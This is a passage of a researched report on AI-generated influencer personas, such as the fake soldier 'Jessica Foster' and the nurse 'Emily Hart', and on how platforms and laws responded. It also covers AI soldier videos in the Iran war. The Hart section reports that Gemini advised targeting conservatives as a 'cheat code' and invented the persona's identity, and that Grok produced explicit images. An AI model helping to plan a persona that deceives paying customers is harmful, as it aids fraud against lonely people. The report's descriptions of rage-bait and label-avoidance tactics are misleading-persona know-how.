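*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on labeling under EU law, cites two studies in which engagement fell when posts carried an AI label. It also cites evidence that labeling some posts may make people more likely to believe misleading AI posts that have no label. An operator who expects a label to reduce likes has a reason to leave it off, and may gain credibility because other people's posts are labeled.

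A label may also change what people think of a post without changing their wider opinions. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested short texts about a policy on a representative sample of British adults. People who saw an AI label rated the text as less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but the label had no significant effect on whether they supported it.

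Even people who accept a warning may not disregard what they have seen. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first, after a warning that the video was fake, people watched a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. They rated his guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). Their average was 0.87, compared with −0.40 among people who saw a version in which background noise hid the confession.

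The third experiment used a character more like Foster, an invented vegan influencer who appeared to confess to eating meat. Participants who had seen a warning gave an average answer of 1.04 when asked whether someone had really seen her eating a burger. Across the experiments, most people relied on the fake confession, including those who said they believed the warning.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge, since the official and the influencer were both fictional. Someone looking at Foster beside Trump would not have had that reason to treat the image as part of a story. Nobody has tested whether seeing such a soldier changes people's impression of Trump or the Army when they know she is invented.

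## What OnlyFans, Fanvue and Instagram did

Foster's operator found an audience on Instagram and charged it on other platforms. Instagram, OnlyFans and Fanvue all had a chance to stop the scheme, but each could see only part of it.

### From a free post to a paid page

Foster's Instagram profile at first linked to an OnlyFans page under the name "jessicanextdoor". According to The Daily Beast, the page was free to join and listed Foster as 2.9 miles away from each of her subscribers. It made money from tips and from fetish pictures, mostly of feet. Seven of her Instagram posts also showed her feet prominently, so followers could see for free the kind of picture the page sold.

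OnlyFans creators need to attract an audience elsewhere because the site does little to help users find them. In written evidence to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, OnlyFans said that it has no traditional search function, so a user can find a creator only by entering the exact account name. It also avoids using algorithms to choose what people see. Fans usually discover a creator on another platform and then follow them to OnlyFans.

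The same evidence, which has figures up to July 2022, helps explain how a free page can make money. Users had to register a payment card before they could see any photo or video, even if the creator charged nothing. If that rule still applied in 2026, everyone viewing Foster's free page had already registered a card they could use to tip her.

Diaz reported tips of over $100 on a single post. The Daily Beast, citing his article, wrote that tips added up to "hundreds of dollars per post", which makes an occasional high look typical. Neither outlet gave subscriber numbers, sales of locked pictures or a total for any period, so Foster's earnings are unknown. They can't be estimated from the reported tips, because most posts may have earned far less and private sales may have brought in more. Emily Hart, a similar persona whose maker came forward, is a better guide to what such an account can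 earn.

### OnlyFans removes the page

OnlyFans requires a verified adult behind every creator account. The company told Ofcom that it rechecked creators every 30 days, that software scanned each upload within two minutes, and that a human moderator reviewed it within 24 hours.

OnlyFans allows AI content only if it clearly features the verified creator and carries a label, according to Passionfruit's *The Ins and Outs of Using AI on Onlyfans Without Being Banned*. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes the May 2026 version of the labeling clause in *AI Generated Content Must Be Labeled* (2026). The clause requires a clear and conspicuous caption with a tag such as "#ai". A creator could therefore use AI to put herself on a beach, but could not sell pictures of an invented soldier, even with a label.

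Diaz wrote that the whole scheme directly violated these terms. Two days later, Silverman and Mantzarlis reported that OnlyFans had verified the account's creator. If the woman in the faceless photographs was that creator, the pictures may have complied with the AI rule, and the deception would have been in selling them as Foster's.

The OnlyFans page was still up when The Daily Beast described it on 12 March. OnlyFans had removed it by the time the Washington Post published its report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried on 20 March. A spokesperson told the Post that the account had broken the site's rules, which require all creators to be verified human adults. NDTV restated this more specifically, saying the creator "had not been verified".

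NDTV's version contradicts what OnlyFans had told Silverman and Mantzarlis a week earlier. It also goes further than the Post's report, which described the rules but did not say that anyone had failed an identity check. An account can have a verified owner and still break the rules, for example by presenting the owner's pictures as someone else's, which would make both of the company's statements true. OnlyFans has not publicly explained the difference.

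The case also shows a limit of identity checks. The reviews that OnlyFans described to Ofcom covered material on its own site, while the fake meetings with presidents were on Instagram. An OnlyFans moderator looking at ordinary photographs of a real woman's feet would have had little reason to object.

Tubefilter's *OnlyFans investor says it will "never use AI in any capacity"* (2026) reported in August that OnlyFans bans fully AI-generated accounts, but that creators were still struggling with impostors who used AI to copy their faces and bodies.

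### Fanvue takes the next one

Diaz had noted that operators of AI influencers were leaving OnlyFans for less strict competitors such as Fanvue. Foster's operator soon moved to Fanvue too. The new page kept the name "jessicanextdoor" and listed its location as Fort Bragg, the North Carolina base that houses the Army's Special Operations Command. It received more than 10,000 likes within days. Fanvue declined to give the Post any information about the account.

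Fanvue treats AI models as a normal type of creator. Its *Community Guidelines* (2025) allow AI-generated media if it carries a "clear and prominent disclosure", which can be a watermark, a caption or a line in the profile. The content must not mislead people, and nobody may publish a deepfake of a real person without that person's documented consent. The consent rule would have barred Foster's pictures with Trump from Fanvue, though no outlet reported seeing them there.

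The Post found that Fanvue labels AI models as "generated or enhanced". Fanvue's *How do I know if a creator is AI?* tells customers to look for the tag at the bottom of the creator's profile text. If the tag was visible when they subscribed, customers cannot get a refund on the grounds that the creator is AI, even if they did not scroll down to it.

Foster's Fanvue profile also included a claim that she answered every message and a request for patience "since i am not a robot", followed by a winking emoji. The same short text thus contained both a disclosure and a denial that she was AI-generated. The emoji may have been a hint that the denial was a joke, but a customer who took the denial seriously would have been misled about what the tag was supposed to make clear.

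It is unclear whether the page broke Fanvue's rules. Fanvue's *AI Generated Content* prohibits anything "intended to deceive" and describes a "Reasonable Person's Test", in which three or more moderators judge whether AI content is acceptable. The company has not said whether moderators applied this test to Foster's page, and there are no reports that it took the page down.

Fanvue also says its AI creators go through the same verification as human ones and are not anonymous. If it followed this procedure, it has identity documents for someone connected with the account. As with OnlyFans, that person might not be the operator.

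Only people who had already followed the link to Fanvue could see the label there, whereas a million followers saw Foster on Instagram without one.

### The Instagram rules that could have applied

Instagram did not require a label on most of what the account posted. According to a version of Meta's help page on AI content from about February 2026, the company may require a label on photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio, but "this requirement does not apply to images". The operator could therefore post an unlabeled AI-generated picture of Foster in the Oval Office without breaking this rule. Meta could require labels on the account's videos, including its first post.

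A 2024 version of Instagram's rule already exempted images, but its wording on video was firmer. Meta "requires" a label on video in that version, but "may require" one in the later version.

Meta can also add a label itself when it finds a signal in a file showing that AI made it. Foster's pictures had no label on them, which suggests that the files had no such signal or that Meta's systems missed it. The notice might also have been in a menu instead of on the post, where Meta puts it if the signal shows only that someone edited a picture with AI. This could have happened if the operator added Foster to real photographs, though no reporter mentioned finding such a notice.

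These labels came about partly because of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions. In February 2024 the Board ruled on a misleadingly edited video of President Joe Biden. It agreed that Meta could leave the video up, but urged the company to label manipulated media more widely. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* says that the company began doing so that May. The Board's preference for labels over removal makes sense for a single misleading video, which viewers can judge once warned, but it is less helpful for an account whose entire identity is false.

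Diaz described another safeguard, in which outside fact-checkers review unpaid posts and Meta acts on their findings. That description was out of date for American posts, because Meta had ended its US fact-checking program in April 2025 and replaced it with notes written by users.

The rule that best fits Foster is Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* policy, under which the company will restrict or disable accounts that misrepresent identity "to mislead or deceive others". Misleading profile details are one of the factors it considers. The policy also bars accounts for fictional characters, but only on Facebook. Instagram allows invented characters, as Lil Miquela's long career there shows, so Meta would have needed to decide that Foster's operator meant to deceive people. The pictures and captions presented her as a serving soldier, and nothing on the profile revealed that she was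 invented.

A related Meta policy fits the case less well. *Inauthentic behaviour*, in a version from a week before the removal, prohibits using inauthentic accounts to deceive people about who is behind them. But the rationale in the American edition, *Inauthentic Behavior*, describes deception by a network of accounts under common control, and nobody has shown that Foster's account belonged to such a network.

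Meta's policy on adult sexual solicitation, which broadly restricts offers of sexual services and pornographic material, could also have applied, because the operator advertised an OnlyFans page on the profile and used suggestive pictures to draw people to it. That would depend largely on what was for sale, and photographs of feet are not necessarily pornographic. The policy would apply equally to a real soldier with the same link.

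### The removal on 19 March

Instagram removed the account on Thursday 19 March 2026, according to La Sicilia. The operator had posted the Strait of Hormuz picture the day before, after the Post's enquiry.

Meta had not answered the Post's questions, but *AI-Generated ‘MAGA Soldier’ Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*, in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, says Meta later confirmed removing the account for violating Instagram's policies. The article summarizes the Post's coverage and does not quote Meta's statement. La Sicilia gives the same general reason and credits the Italian news agency ANSA. None of these reports says which policy the account violated.

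La Sicilia infers from Meta's usual practice that Instagram acted against deceptive and inauthentic behavior, not against AI images as such. This is plausible, since Meta's rules did not require a label on AI images, but the adult link could have been the reason instead.

The timing strongly suggests that the press prompted Instagram's decision. Users had been calling Foster a fake in the comments for some time, and several outlets had exposed her more than a week before Instagram acted, but the removal came soon after the Post contacted Meta. A review may already have been under way, perhaps because of the earlier articles.

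A removal by Meta does not prove that an account broke a rule. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the company's automated systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users often had to appeal to other AI systems. Foster's operator has not publicly contested the removal.

### How Meta decides to disable an account

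The fullest public description of this process comes from a case about a real person. In 2025 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, which took it up on 20 January, according to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The Board upheld the ban in its own *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June. This was its first ruling on the permanent loss of an account.

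The decision describes two routes to permanent removal. The first is a single sufficiently serious violation. Meta's examples include child sexual exploitation, credible threats of violence and dealing in high-risk drugs.

The second route is through strikes, which Meta may add to an account when it removes a post. A first strike usually brings only a warning, and strikes expire after a year. Facebook users who collect more can face increasingly long suspensions. Instagram's intermediate penalty is instead a ban on live broadcasts. Meta disables an account that collects enough strikes. The account in the Board's case had received ten live-broadcast restrictions, seven of them for 30 days each.

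Neither route obviously fits Foster. Her pictures threatened nobody, and the account was less than four months old, with no reports that Instagram had removed any of its posts. It could have collected strikes without anyone outside Meta knowing. But the policy on false identity lets Meta act against an account because of what it is, without counting violations post by post. This is another reason to think Meta removed the account for false identity, though that remains a guess.

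*Account Integrity*, Meta's general policy on disabling accounts, says the company notifies users each time it removes content and usually explains the violation. If Meta did something similar when it disabled the account, the operator knows more about the reason than the public does.

The journalist in the Board's case got the threats reviewed only by complaining to people she knew at Meta. The Board was troubled that someone without those connections would have had no recourse. Foster's case involved far less danger, but Instagram also appears to have acted only after someone with unusual access asked about the account. Ordinary users who recognized the fake could report it or leave a comment.

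The Board also criticized Meta's rules. One Meta page sets the threshold for a possible 30-day posting ban at five strikes, while another sets it at ten. The Board received more than 750 usable public comments, many from people who did not understand why they had lost their accounts. It cannot hear such appeals directly, and took this case only because Meta referred it.

### Copies and a new label

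Foster's pictures kept circulating after Instagram removed the account. Copycat accounts soon appeared, but NDTV did not name them or establish whether Foster's operator ran any of them. The "Anna Blackwell" account, created on X in July 2026, also used pictures from Foster's page.

OnlyFans told Ofcom that it tracks internet addresses and devices to stop banned users from opening new accounts. That may keep an operator from returning to OnlyFans, but it doesn't stop them from moving to Fanvue.

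Around August 2026, Instagram changed the rule that had exempted most of Foster's posts. Engadget's *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* describes a new, compulsory "AI-generated profile" label for accounts that feature an AI-generated person. It replaced an optional "AI creator" label. An Instagram spokesperson explained that users disliked finding out that an apparently human profile showed someone who did not exist.

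Instagram's new rule applies to the persona rather than to each file, so an operator can no longer avoid it by posting still images. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* reports that people who only use AI in their creative work do not need the label, and that those who apply it voluntarily will not lose reach. Instagram looks for unlabeled profiles itself and may show them to fewer people.

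An account like Foster's would now need the label. The stated penalty for omitting it is reduced reach, which would matter a great deal to an operator who depends on reaching strangers. But the penalty works only if Instagram notices the account, and Foster's reached a million followers while users were publicly pointing out its mistakes.

Hill (2026), in *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women*, reported in June that Instagram and TikTok were also moving to remove AI influencers that appeared to use Black women's content without consent.

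### Which laws required a label

In March 2026, no general US federal law required Foster's operator to reveal that she was AI-generated. Many states had laws on political deepfakes, but these mostly concern candidates in the period before an election. Since 2019, California has required disclosure for bots used to mislead people in order to sell something or influence a vote. That law covers accounts whose posts are substantially automated, but a person probably chose and posted Foster's pictures. General bans on deceptive business practices, which apply whether or not AI is involved, could have covered the sales.

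Two American laws due to take effect later in 2026 came closer to covering Foster. New York's law on "synthetic performers", which takes effect in June, requires advertisers to disclose when they knowingly use an AI-generated performer who is not recognizable as a real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Foster fits that description of a performer well. It is less clear whether a court would treat an Instagram picture as an advertisement on the grounds that the profile linked to a paid page.

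California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers postponed from January to August 2026, requires the companies behind large AI generators to put hidden provenance data in the images, video and audio their systems make. The companies must also let users add a visible label, but the Act does not require someone like Foster's operator to add one.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required people who use AI professionally to disclose any deepfake they produce. The duty can apply to someone outside the EU if people inside it see the result. Foster's operator was making money and had attracted attention in Spain, so an account like hers could fall under the law today, though the duty did not yet apply in March.

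The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and falsely appears authentic. Foster's selfies with Putin and Trump clearly meet this definition, so the law might require labels on them. Pictures of her alone, such as one in an army bunk, are a harder case because she resembles no existing person. A regulator would have to argue that resembling a real setting or the Army was enough.

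Fanvue tells customers that it is "required by law" to label AI creators, without naming the law. It was already saying this in March, before either the New York law or Article 50 took effect.

### Whether inventing a soldier is a crime

Because Jessica Foster is not a real person, any criminal charge would have to be against her operator. A Pentagon official told Military.com that impersonating a member of the armed forces breaks federal law, but the main statutes are narrower than that.

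The Stolen Valor Act of 2013 makes it a crime to falsely claim certain military honors to obtain money or another tangible benefit. These honors include the Medal of Honor, the Purple Heart and several combat badges. The law does not cover false claims to be a soldier or to have graduated from Ranger School, as Foster's insignia implied she had. Congress wrote the law narrowly because the Supreme Court had struck down an earlier version in 2012, ruling that the First Amendment protected a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor.

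The Act punishes people who present themselves as recipients of listed medals. Even if Foster's uniform had included one, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that putting it on an invented character counts as the operator posing as a recipient. The federal ban on wearing a uniform without permission is similarly hard to apply, since nobody wore one.

A third statute makes it a crime to pretend to be an officer or employee of the United States and obtain money in that role. The operator collected tips under the name of a supposed soldier. But a prosecutor would need to show that the law covers an AI-generated persona with no real rank, and that subscribers were paying Foster as a soldier, not just for pictures of her feet. Ordinary fraud law might be simpler because it does not depend on military status, but it would still require evidence that the operator intended to obtain money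 through lies that mattered to the people paying.

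## Emily Hart, a similar account whose maker came forward

Foster's operator has never explained the account, but the operator of a similar persona has. EJ Dickson, a reporter who had been following AI-generated conservative women since Trump's 2024 election victory, found the person behind "Emily Hart", a fictional pro-Trump nurse. He was a 22-year-old medical student in northern India. Dickson told his story in WIRED on 21 April 2026, identifying him by the pseudonym "Sam". Sam later spoke at length to a podcast from KQED, a public broadcaster in California.

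Sam created Hart in January 2026. She had more than 10,000 Instagram followers within about a month. He sold explicit pictures of her on Fanvue. Instagram removed the account in February. Most of the figures for Hart's reach and income come from Sam, and some conflict.

### Why Sam chose an American conservative

Sam wanted money for travel, protein powder and a possible move to the United States. According to KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, the part-time jobs open to Indian students pay about a dollar an hour, or roughly $100 a month for four hours a day. He had already tried online fitness coaching, selling study notes and making AI videos for YouTube.

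Then Sam came across an Instagram account of a "blonde military girl" pictured with Donald Trump. He could tell she was AI-generated, but she had an enormous audience, and he decided to copy the idea. His description fits Foster, whose account was one or two months old at the time, but he did not name the account, and Foster was not the only blonde military persona online that January.

Sam first tried an Indian version, which failed. Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, was poor at generating a realistic Indian woman, which he blamed on training material dominated by American culture. He also concluded that Indian men were less willing to pay than Americans, who were used to tipping.

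Even after Sam changed the nationality, his generic pictures of attractive women attracted little attention, according to ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026), a summary of the WIRED report. He asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for advice. The Latin Times reports that it warned him that with generic content he would be "competing with a million other models". Image generators have made pictures of beautiful women almost free to produce, so one more picture has little value unless something sets the woman apart.

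Gemini suggested giving the woman a personality. Sam told KQED that people were supposed to feel a connection with her before buying from her. Gemini also generated her name, job and hometown of Buffalo, New York. To create her looks, Sam fed a picture of the actress Sydney Sweeney, who is popular with Trump supporters, into a custom AI tool.

### Gemini's advice and Google's response

Sam gave WIRED a transcript in which Gemini recommended the "MAGA/conservative niche" and called it a "cheat code". ThePrint quotes the chatbot's reasoning that conservatives, especially older American men, often had "higher disposable income" and were more loyal.

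A Google spokesperson told WIRED that Gemini is "designed to offer neutral responses that don't favor any political ideology or viewpoint". That is a reasonable answer to a charge of political bias, since recommending conservatives as customers does not mean agreeing or disagreeing with them. But it does not address whether a chatbot should help someone sell an invented woman to lonely older men. That depends partly on what Sam had told Gemini. If he had asked only how to market an AI-generated model, the answer was ordinary commercial advice, but if he had said that customers would think she was real, Gemini was helping to plan a deception. The passages quoted in later coverage do not show which he did.

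Gemini may also have mattered less than the "cheat code" remark suggests. Sam had already seen the military account succeed with pictures of Trump. He also told KQED that Hart started as a fairly generic nurse, and that her first four or five messages came from Trump supporters in their sixties and seventies. By that account, he had evidence of who was interested before he made her political. ThePrint's summary puts the failed generic pictures and Gemini's suggestion before Hart's launch, so the order is uncertain.

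### How the posts found an audience

Sam studied how Trump supporters talked online and wrote captions against abortion and immigration, though he did not hold these views. One caption challenged readers to unfollow Hart if they disagreed that "Christ is king". He called the method "rage bait". Supporters commented in agreement and liberals in anger. Instagram counts both as engagement, so the critics helped spread the posts.

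Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, described the same advantage when she spoke to the Washington Post about Foster. She said the political gloss on such accounts helps their pictures get into people's feeds (Washington Post report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Sam also made non-political videos, four to six seconds long, that showed Hart in everyday clothes, with a picture of her in a swimsuit inserted for a fraction of a second. Viewers who wanted to see the picture properly had to replay the video, often four or five times. Sam believed that Instagram treated the replays as a sign of quality. He told KQED that these videos got between 10,000 and 50,000 views, while his ordinary ones got 200 or 300.

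Gemini often made mistakes with hair and eyes, so Sam put Hart in a red MAGA hat and sunglasses, sometimes indoors and at night. The accessories left less of her face to keep consistent from one picture to the next, and the hat also made her politics obvious.

Sam's figures for his overall reach are hard to reconcile. NDTV quotes him telling WIRED that "every reel" (Instagram's name for a short video) drew three, five or ten million views. He told KQED that Hart took three weeks to gain her first 1,000 followers, then reached 14,000 or 15,000 a week later, with 20 million views. Seven reels with three million views each would exceed that total, and the ordinary videos he described got only a few hundred views. Most likely, a few reels did extremely well and Sam generalized from them.

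Instagram had removed Hart's account two months before the WIRED report, but her Facebook page was still up. One X user dismissed the story, writing that the account had only 3,800 followers and a few hundred likes per post. That user was probably looking at the Facebook page or at an imitation.

### Where the money came from

Instagram restricts nudity, so Sam advertised there and sold the explicit pictures on Fanvue, which accepts AI-generated models. He made the nudes with Grok, xAI's chatbot, because Gemini would not generate them. Customers paid a subscription fee, then paid more to unlock certain pictures and messages. Sam automated some of the conversation with a Fanvue AI tool that writes replies based on earlier chats. He also sold T-shirts with slogans mocking Democrats.

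Tips surprised him most. Customers sent $10 or $20 just for a reply, and one sent $50.

In an X post that The Daily Dot (2026) reproduces, Dickson wrote that Sam had made "just a few grand". NDTV and ThePrint report a few thousand dollars a month, and KQED says he made a few thousand within days of starting on Fanvue. These figures could all describe the same money, because the Instagram account lasted two months at most and was popular only toward the end, so one good month may have brought in nearly all of it. The Daily Dot says the proceeds were more than enough to help someone pay for medical school, which sounds like more than Dickson described.

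It was still a lot of money for a student in Sam's position. Three thousand dollars, for example, would be two and a half years' pay from the part-time work he had rejected. He told WIRED that he spent only 30 to 50 minutes a day on Hart.

### Why a million followers do not reveal an income

The earnings of an account like Hart's or Foster's are roughly its number of followers times the share who pay times the average amount each payer spends. The table shows four examples, before the platform takes its cut. The figures are invented and don't come from either account.

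| Hypothetical account | Followers | Share who pay | Average spending per month | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with keen followers | 10,000 | 2% | $15 | $3,000 |
| Large, with equally keen followers | 1,000,000 | 2% | $15 | $300,000 |
| Large, with mostly casual followers | 1,000,000 | 0.02% | $15 | $3,000 |
| Large, with small tips | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | $5 | $10,000 |

The second account earns 100 times as much as the third from the same number of followers, so knowing that an account has a million followers is not enough to tell whether its operator is getting rich or earning about as much as Sam did.

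Foster's followers may well have been less likely to pay than Hart's. The foot photos that The Daily Beast found on her free OnlyFans page appeal to fewer people than nudes do. Many may also have followed her for Messi, Trump or the novelty of the pictures. But her account lasted about twice as long as Hart's, and even a tiny share of her million followers would be a lot of customers.

An average also doesn't show how spending is divided among customers. If 200 customers spend $3,000 in a month, they might each spend $15, or ten of them might spend $300 each while the rest pay nothing. Diaz's report of tips above $100 on one of Foster's posts could reflect a few generous customers or many who each tipped a small amount.

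### Whether conservatives were easier to fool

Sam told WIRED that Trump's supporters were "super dumb people" who "fall for it". His main evidence was that a second persona, made for liberals, had failed. The Daily Beast repeated his insult in its headline, *Scammer Dupes ‘Dumb’ MAGA Men With AI Model*.

The liberal woman had dyed red hair and a nose ring, and posed with coffee in Bushwick, a fashionable part of Brooklyn. Sam said people recognized her as AI, called her "slop" and mostly ignored her, while men asked Hart if she was single.

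The comparison was unfair. Dickson, who saw both personas, told KQED that the liberal one was generic and less developed than Hart. Sam had spent weeks on Hart and was still busy with her when he tried the second account. He also made only one liberal persona. His first attempts at other kinds of women had failed too, and if he had stopped there, he might have concluded that AI models don't attract anyone.

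Another explanation for Hart's success, Dickson suggested, is that Trump's movement has a much stronger visual style than progressives do. A red hat and a flag bikini immediately identify a woman as a Trump supporter, but no outfit does the same for a liberal. This would make a conservative persona easier to design even if both audiences were equally good at spotting AI. Dickson also thinks Hart's audience was probably less familiar with technology and more gullible, though she added that some liberals are easily duped.

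Sam's description of his customers also weakens his claim. Hart's Instagram profile had no AI label, but he said he told people on Fanvue that she was artificial, including in messages after they tipped. Some replied that they had already guessed and would support her anyway because she supported Trump. If that is true, those customers were not fooled, and their payments are evidence of what they enjoyed rather than what they believed.

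Others seem to have been less sure. According to Dickson, men would ask whether Hart was real or AI, then describe their loneliness, their unhappy marriages or the death of a parent. She thinks many were willing to suspend disbelief in return for a feeling of intimacy, and that Hart appealed to them because she seemed to share and validate all their opinions. A man of any politics could want that enough to avoid looking closely at the evidence.

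Some liberals may also have thought Hart was a real woman. Sam's rage bait worked because liberals argued angrily with her in the comments, and people do not usually argue about abortion with someone they think is fake. A few may have known that she was AI and wanted to warn others.

Hart also had far too few followers to represent a political movement. More than 77 million Americans voted for Trump in 2024. Even if all 15,000 of her followers had been among them, they would have been about one in every 5,000 of his voters. Sam also said that some of the men who contacted him were from Germany and Switzerland.

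Controlled experiments are better evidence because people from both parties judge the same material. Republicans scored slightly lower in the video study by Xue and colleagues, which gives Sam's claim limited support. But participants from both parties made many mistakes, and the clips showed everyday scenes, not attractive strangers who agreed with the viewer's politics. A persona designed to flatter liberals might fool many of them.

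Age could explain part of any difference between the parties. Republicans are older than Democrats on average, and Kim and Kim found that accuracy fell with age among people judging portraits on phones. Hart's first messages came from men in their sixties and seventies, who might have been just as easy to fool if they had been liberals.

The New York Times also found no similar left-leaning network when it investigated pro-Trump avatars on TikTok. But operators who have heard that conservatives are a "cheat code" will make more conservative personas, whether or not the advice is right. To test the advice, someone would need to create several equally polished personas for each side, promote them the same way, and ask viewers whether they thought the women were real.

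### What Hart suggests about Foster's operator

Sam's experience shows that one person with consumer AI tools and less than an hour a day can run a popular political persona. Foster's account posted about once every two days, while Sam worked on Hart daily, so the number of posts does not imply that a team ran Foster's account. Foster's pictures with world leaders may have taken more effort, and the operator had to follow the news, but one person could have done both.

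Hart's pictures were all AI-generated, but Foster's OnlyFans page appeared to show a real woman. Unless that woman ran the Foster account herself, at least two people were involved in it.

The Hart account also shows that a persona's politics may reveal little about its operator's. Sam joked with his friends about Trump's supporters while writing captions to please them. Foster's operator might admire Trump, dislike him or be interested only in the attention he brings.

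Sam also didn't need to live in the United States. He knew the country from its politics, *Friends* and the *Grand Theft Auto* video games. When he accidentally set the location on Hart's Facebook profile to New Delhi, a man noticed, asked whether she had visited India and warned her it was unsafe for women. Foster's misplaced first name and the "Border of Peace" could be similar slips by a foreigner, but an American who had never served in the Army could also get a name tape wrong.

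Instagram removed Hart's account for suspected "fraudulent activity" two months before WIRED published its report, so Meta can act against such a persona without a news story. It could have found Foster's account the same way, although the timing of that removal still suggests that press coverage prompted it. Hart's Facebook page was still up on 21 April, even though Meta owns both platforms.

A profit motive is enough to explain everything publicly known about Foster, and the links to paid pages are direct evidence that her operator had one. The operator could also have had a political motive. Donovan told the Post that the biggest risk is that someone could use the same strategy for information warfare. A propagandist could copy Sam's methods, including the paid page, which would bring in money and make the account look like an ordinary scam.

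## AI-generated soldiers in the Iran war

Sam spent weeks turning Emily Hart into a character. Many people who posted fake soldiers during the Iran war put less work into each one. A soldier might appear in only one short video, and someone else would read much the same script in the next.

The war began on 28 February 2026 with US and Israeli strikes. By 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of the fact-checking team BBC Verify thought the war might already have broken the record for viral AI fakes in a conflict, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. The fakes most similar to the Foster pictures are videos of Iranian women as soldiers and pilots, and videos of American service members crying or stranded.

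### "Habibi, come to Iran"

The Iranian women stood beside fighter jets or in army camps and told the viewer, in English, "Habibi, come to Iran". ("Habibi" is an Arabic endearment.) The line imitated a TikTok trend in which people invite viewers to a destination and show off its luxuries. The first of these videos appeared in late February, according to *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength*, a case study by Alethea, a US company that sells software for detecting online manipulation.

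BBC fact-checkers found hundreds of videos of AI-generated soldiers with closely matching scripts, according to NDTV's *Are Iranian Women In Combat Against US, Israel?*. Most of the accounts were less than a month old, and many had nearly identical usernames, profile pictures and captions. Some videos had millions of views. ThePrint's *Iranian women in military uniform flooding social media are AI* (2026) put the combined total at more than 10 million views, while Alethea counted more than 25 million. Neither published a list of the videos it counted, so the totals may cover different accounts or dates.

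TikTok removed 52 accounts for breaking its rules on spam, fake engagement and AI-generated content. By then the videos had spread to Instagram and Facebook, and ThePrint reported on 12 March that new ones were still appearing there.

Soch Fact Check (2026) traced one clip of a woman filming herself near fighter jets to a TikTok account whose profile read "Iran miltry". The caption was about Iranians raising their voices for "freedom, justice, and human rights". Alethea found the same caption throughout the network it studied, so this account was probably part of that network. The original post had an AI label, but people on Facebook and Instagram shared the clip as footage of a real officer. TikTok displays its label alongside the video, so a copy posted elsewhere can easily lose it.

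Detection software gave mixed results. One service, Sightengine, was nearly inconclusive, putting the probability that the clip was AI-generated at 59 percent. Two models on another service, DeepFake-O-Meter, gave 100 percent and 94.3 percent.

### The ban on women in combat

Iran's rules for women also gave reason to doubt the videos. In March 2026, Iran did not allow women to serve in combat roles, and only men had to do military service. Iranian law also required women to cover their hair in public, which many of the women in the videos did not do. Soch Fact Check found that one woman's clothes did not match the uniforms of real Iranian policewomen and female military personnel, which include a headscarf.

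The ban on women in combat cast doubt on all the female fighter pilots at once, whereas a distorted hand or a misshapen jet is evidence against only one video. Viewers could look up the ban without any skill in analyzing images, and it was just as useful for judging a blurry copy as the original. A better image generator could fix a misshapen jet, but to make the videos consistent with the ban, an operator would have had to replace the women with men and give up the idea that made the videos popular.

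Reporters could not use such a rule to expose Foster, because women serve in the US Army, including in combat. They had to rely on her contradictory insignia, the missing Army record and the lack of any history outside her account.

The ban showed that the scenes misrepresented Iran's armed forces, but not that AI had made them, since someone could have filmed an actress in costume. It also became less useful as the war went on. Euronews' *Iran parades armed women in streets as questions over AI videos grow* (2026) reported that in late April, Iranian state media promoted footage of women with Kalashnikov rifles, some without the full hijab, parading through at least six cities. Researchers suspected that some of this footage was AI-generated too, and Euronews could not verify it. A viewer who still relied on the ban to spot fakes might have dismissed a real parade. In September, the Russian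 newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reported that Iran had begun training women as snipers.

### A trend or a campaign

TikTok said the 52 accounts did not appear to belong to a covert influence operation, and suggested that some users were copying a popular trend for views and income. Alethea suspected an operation to make Iran look strong but did not name anyone responsible.

Alethea's evidence included identical captions, accounts created at about the same time, and usernames that were random strings or variations on "Fatimah". Some accounts had no followers but millions of likes, and many comments were nearly identical. These signs suggest automation or a few people running many accounts. They are much weaker evidence of a political motive, because someone trying to make money from views would also have reason to create accounts in bulk and buy likes.

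The accounts also used #WomanLifeFreedom and #FreeIran, hashtags from the protest movement against Iran's government. Alethea thought this might be an attempt to drown out dissidents. It could also have been a way to reach people already searching for news about Iran.

TikTok has data that an outside company does not, such as which devices people used to log in, but it has an interest in denying that a government manipulated its platform. Alethea sells a product for detecting such campaigns, so it has an interest in finding them. Neither company has published enough evidence to settle the question.

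### The crying Americans

Similar fake videos of weeping soldiers had circulated about Ukraine before the Iran war. One was still being shared in September 2026, when Full Fact's *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook* (2026) covered it again.

The most detailed study of the American version is *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Tuquero found at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI-generated service members. She totaled their followers and views, examined the uniforms and any links, and questioned the platforms and outside experts. She does not explain how she searched for the accounts, so 11 is a minimum, not an estimate of the total.

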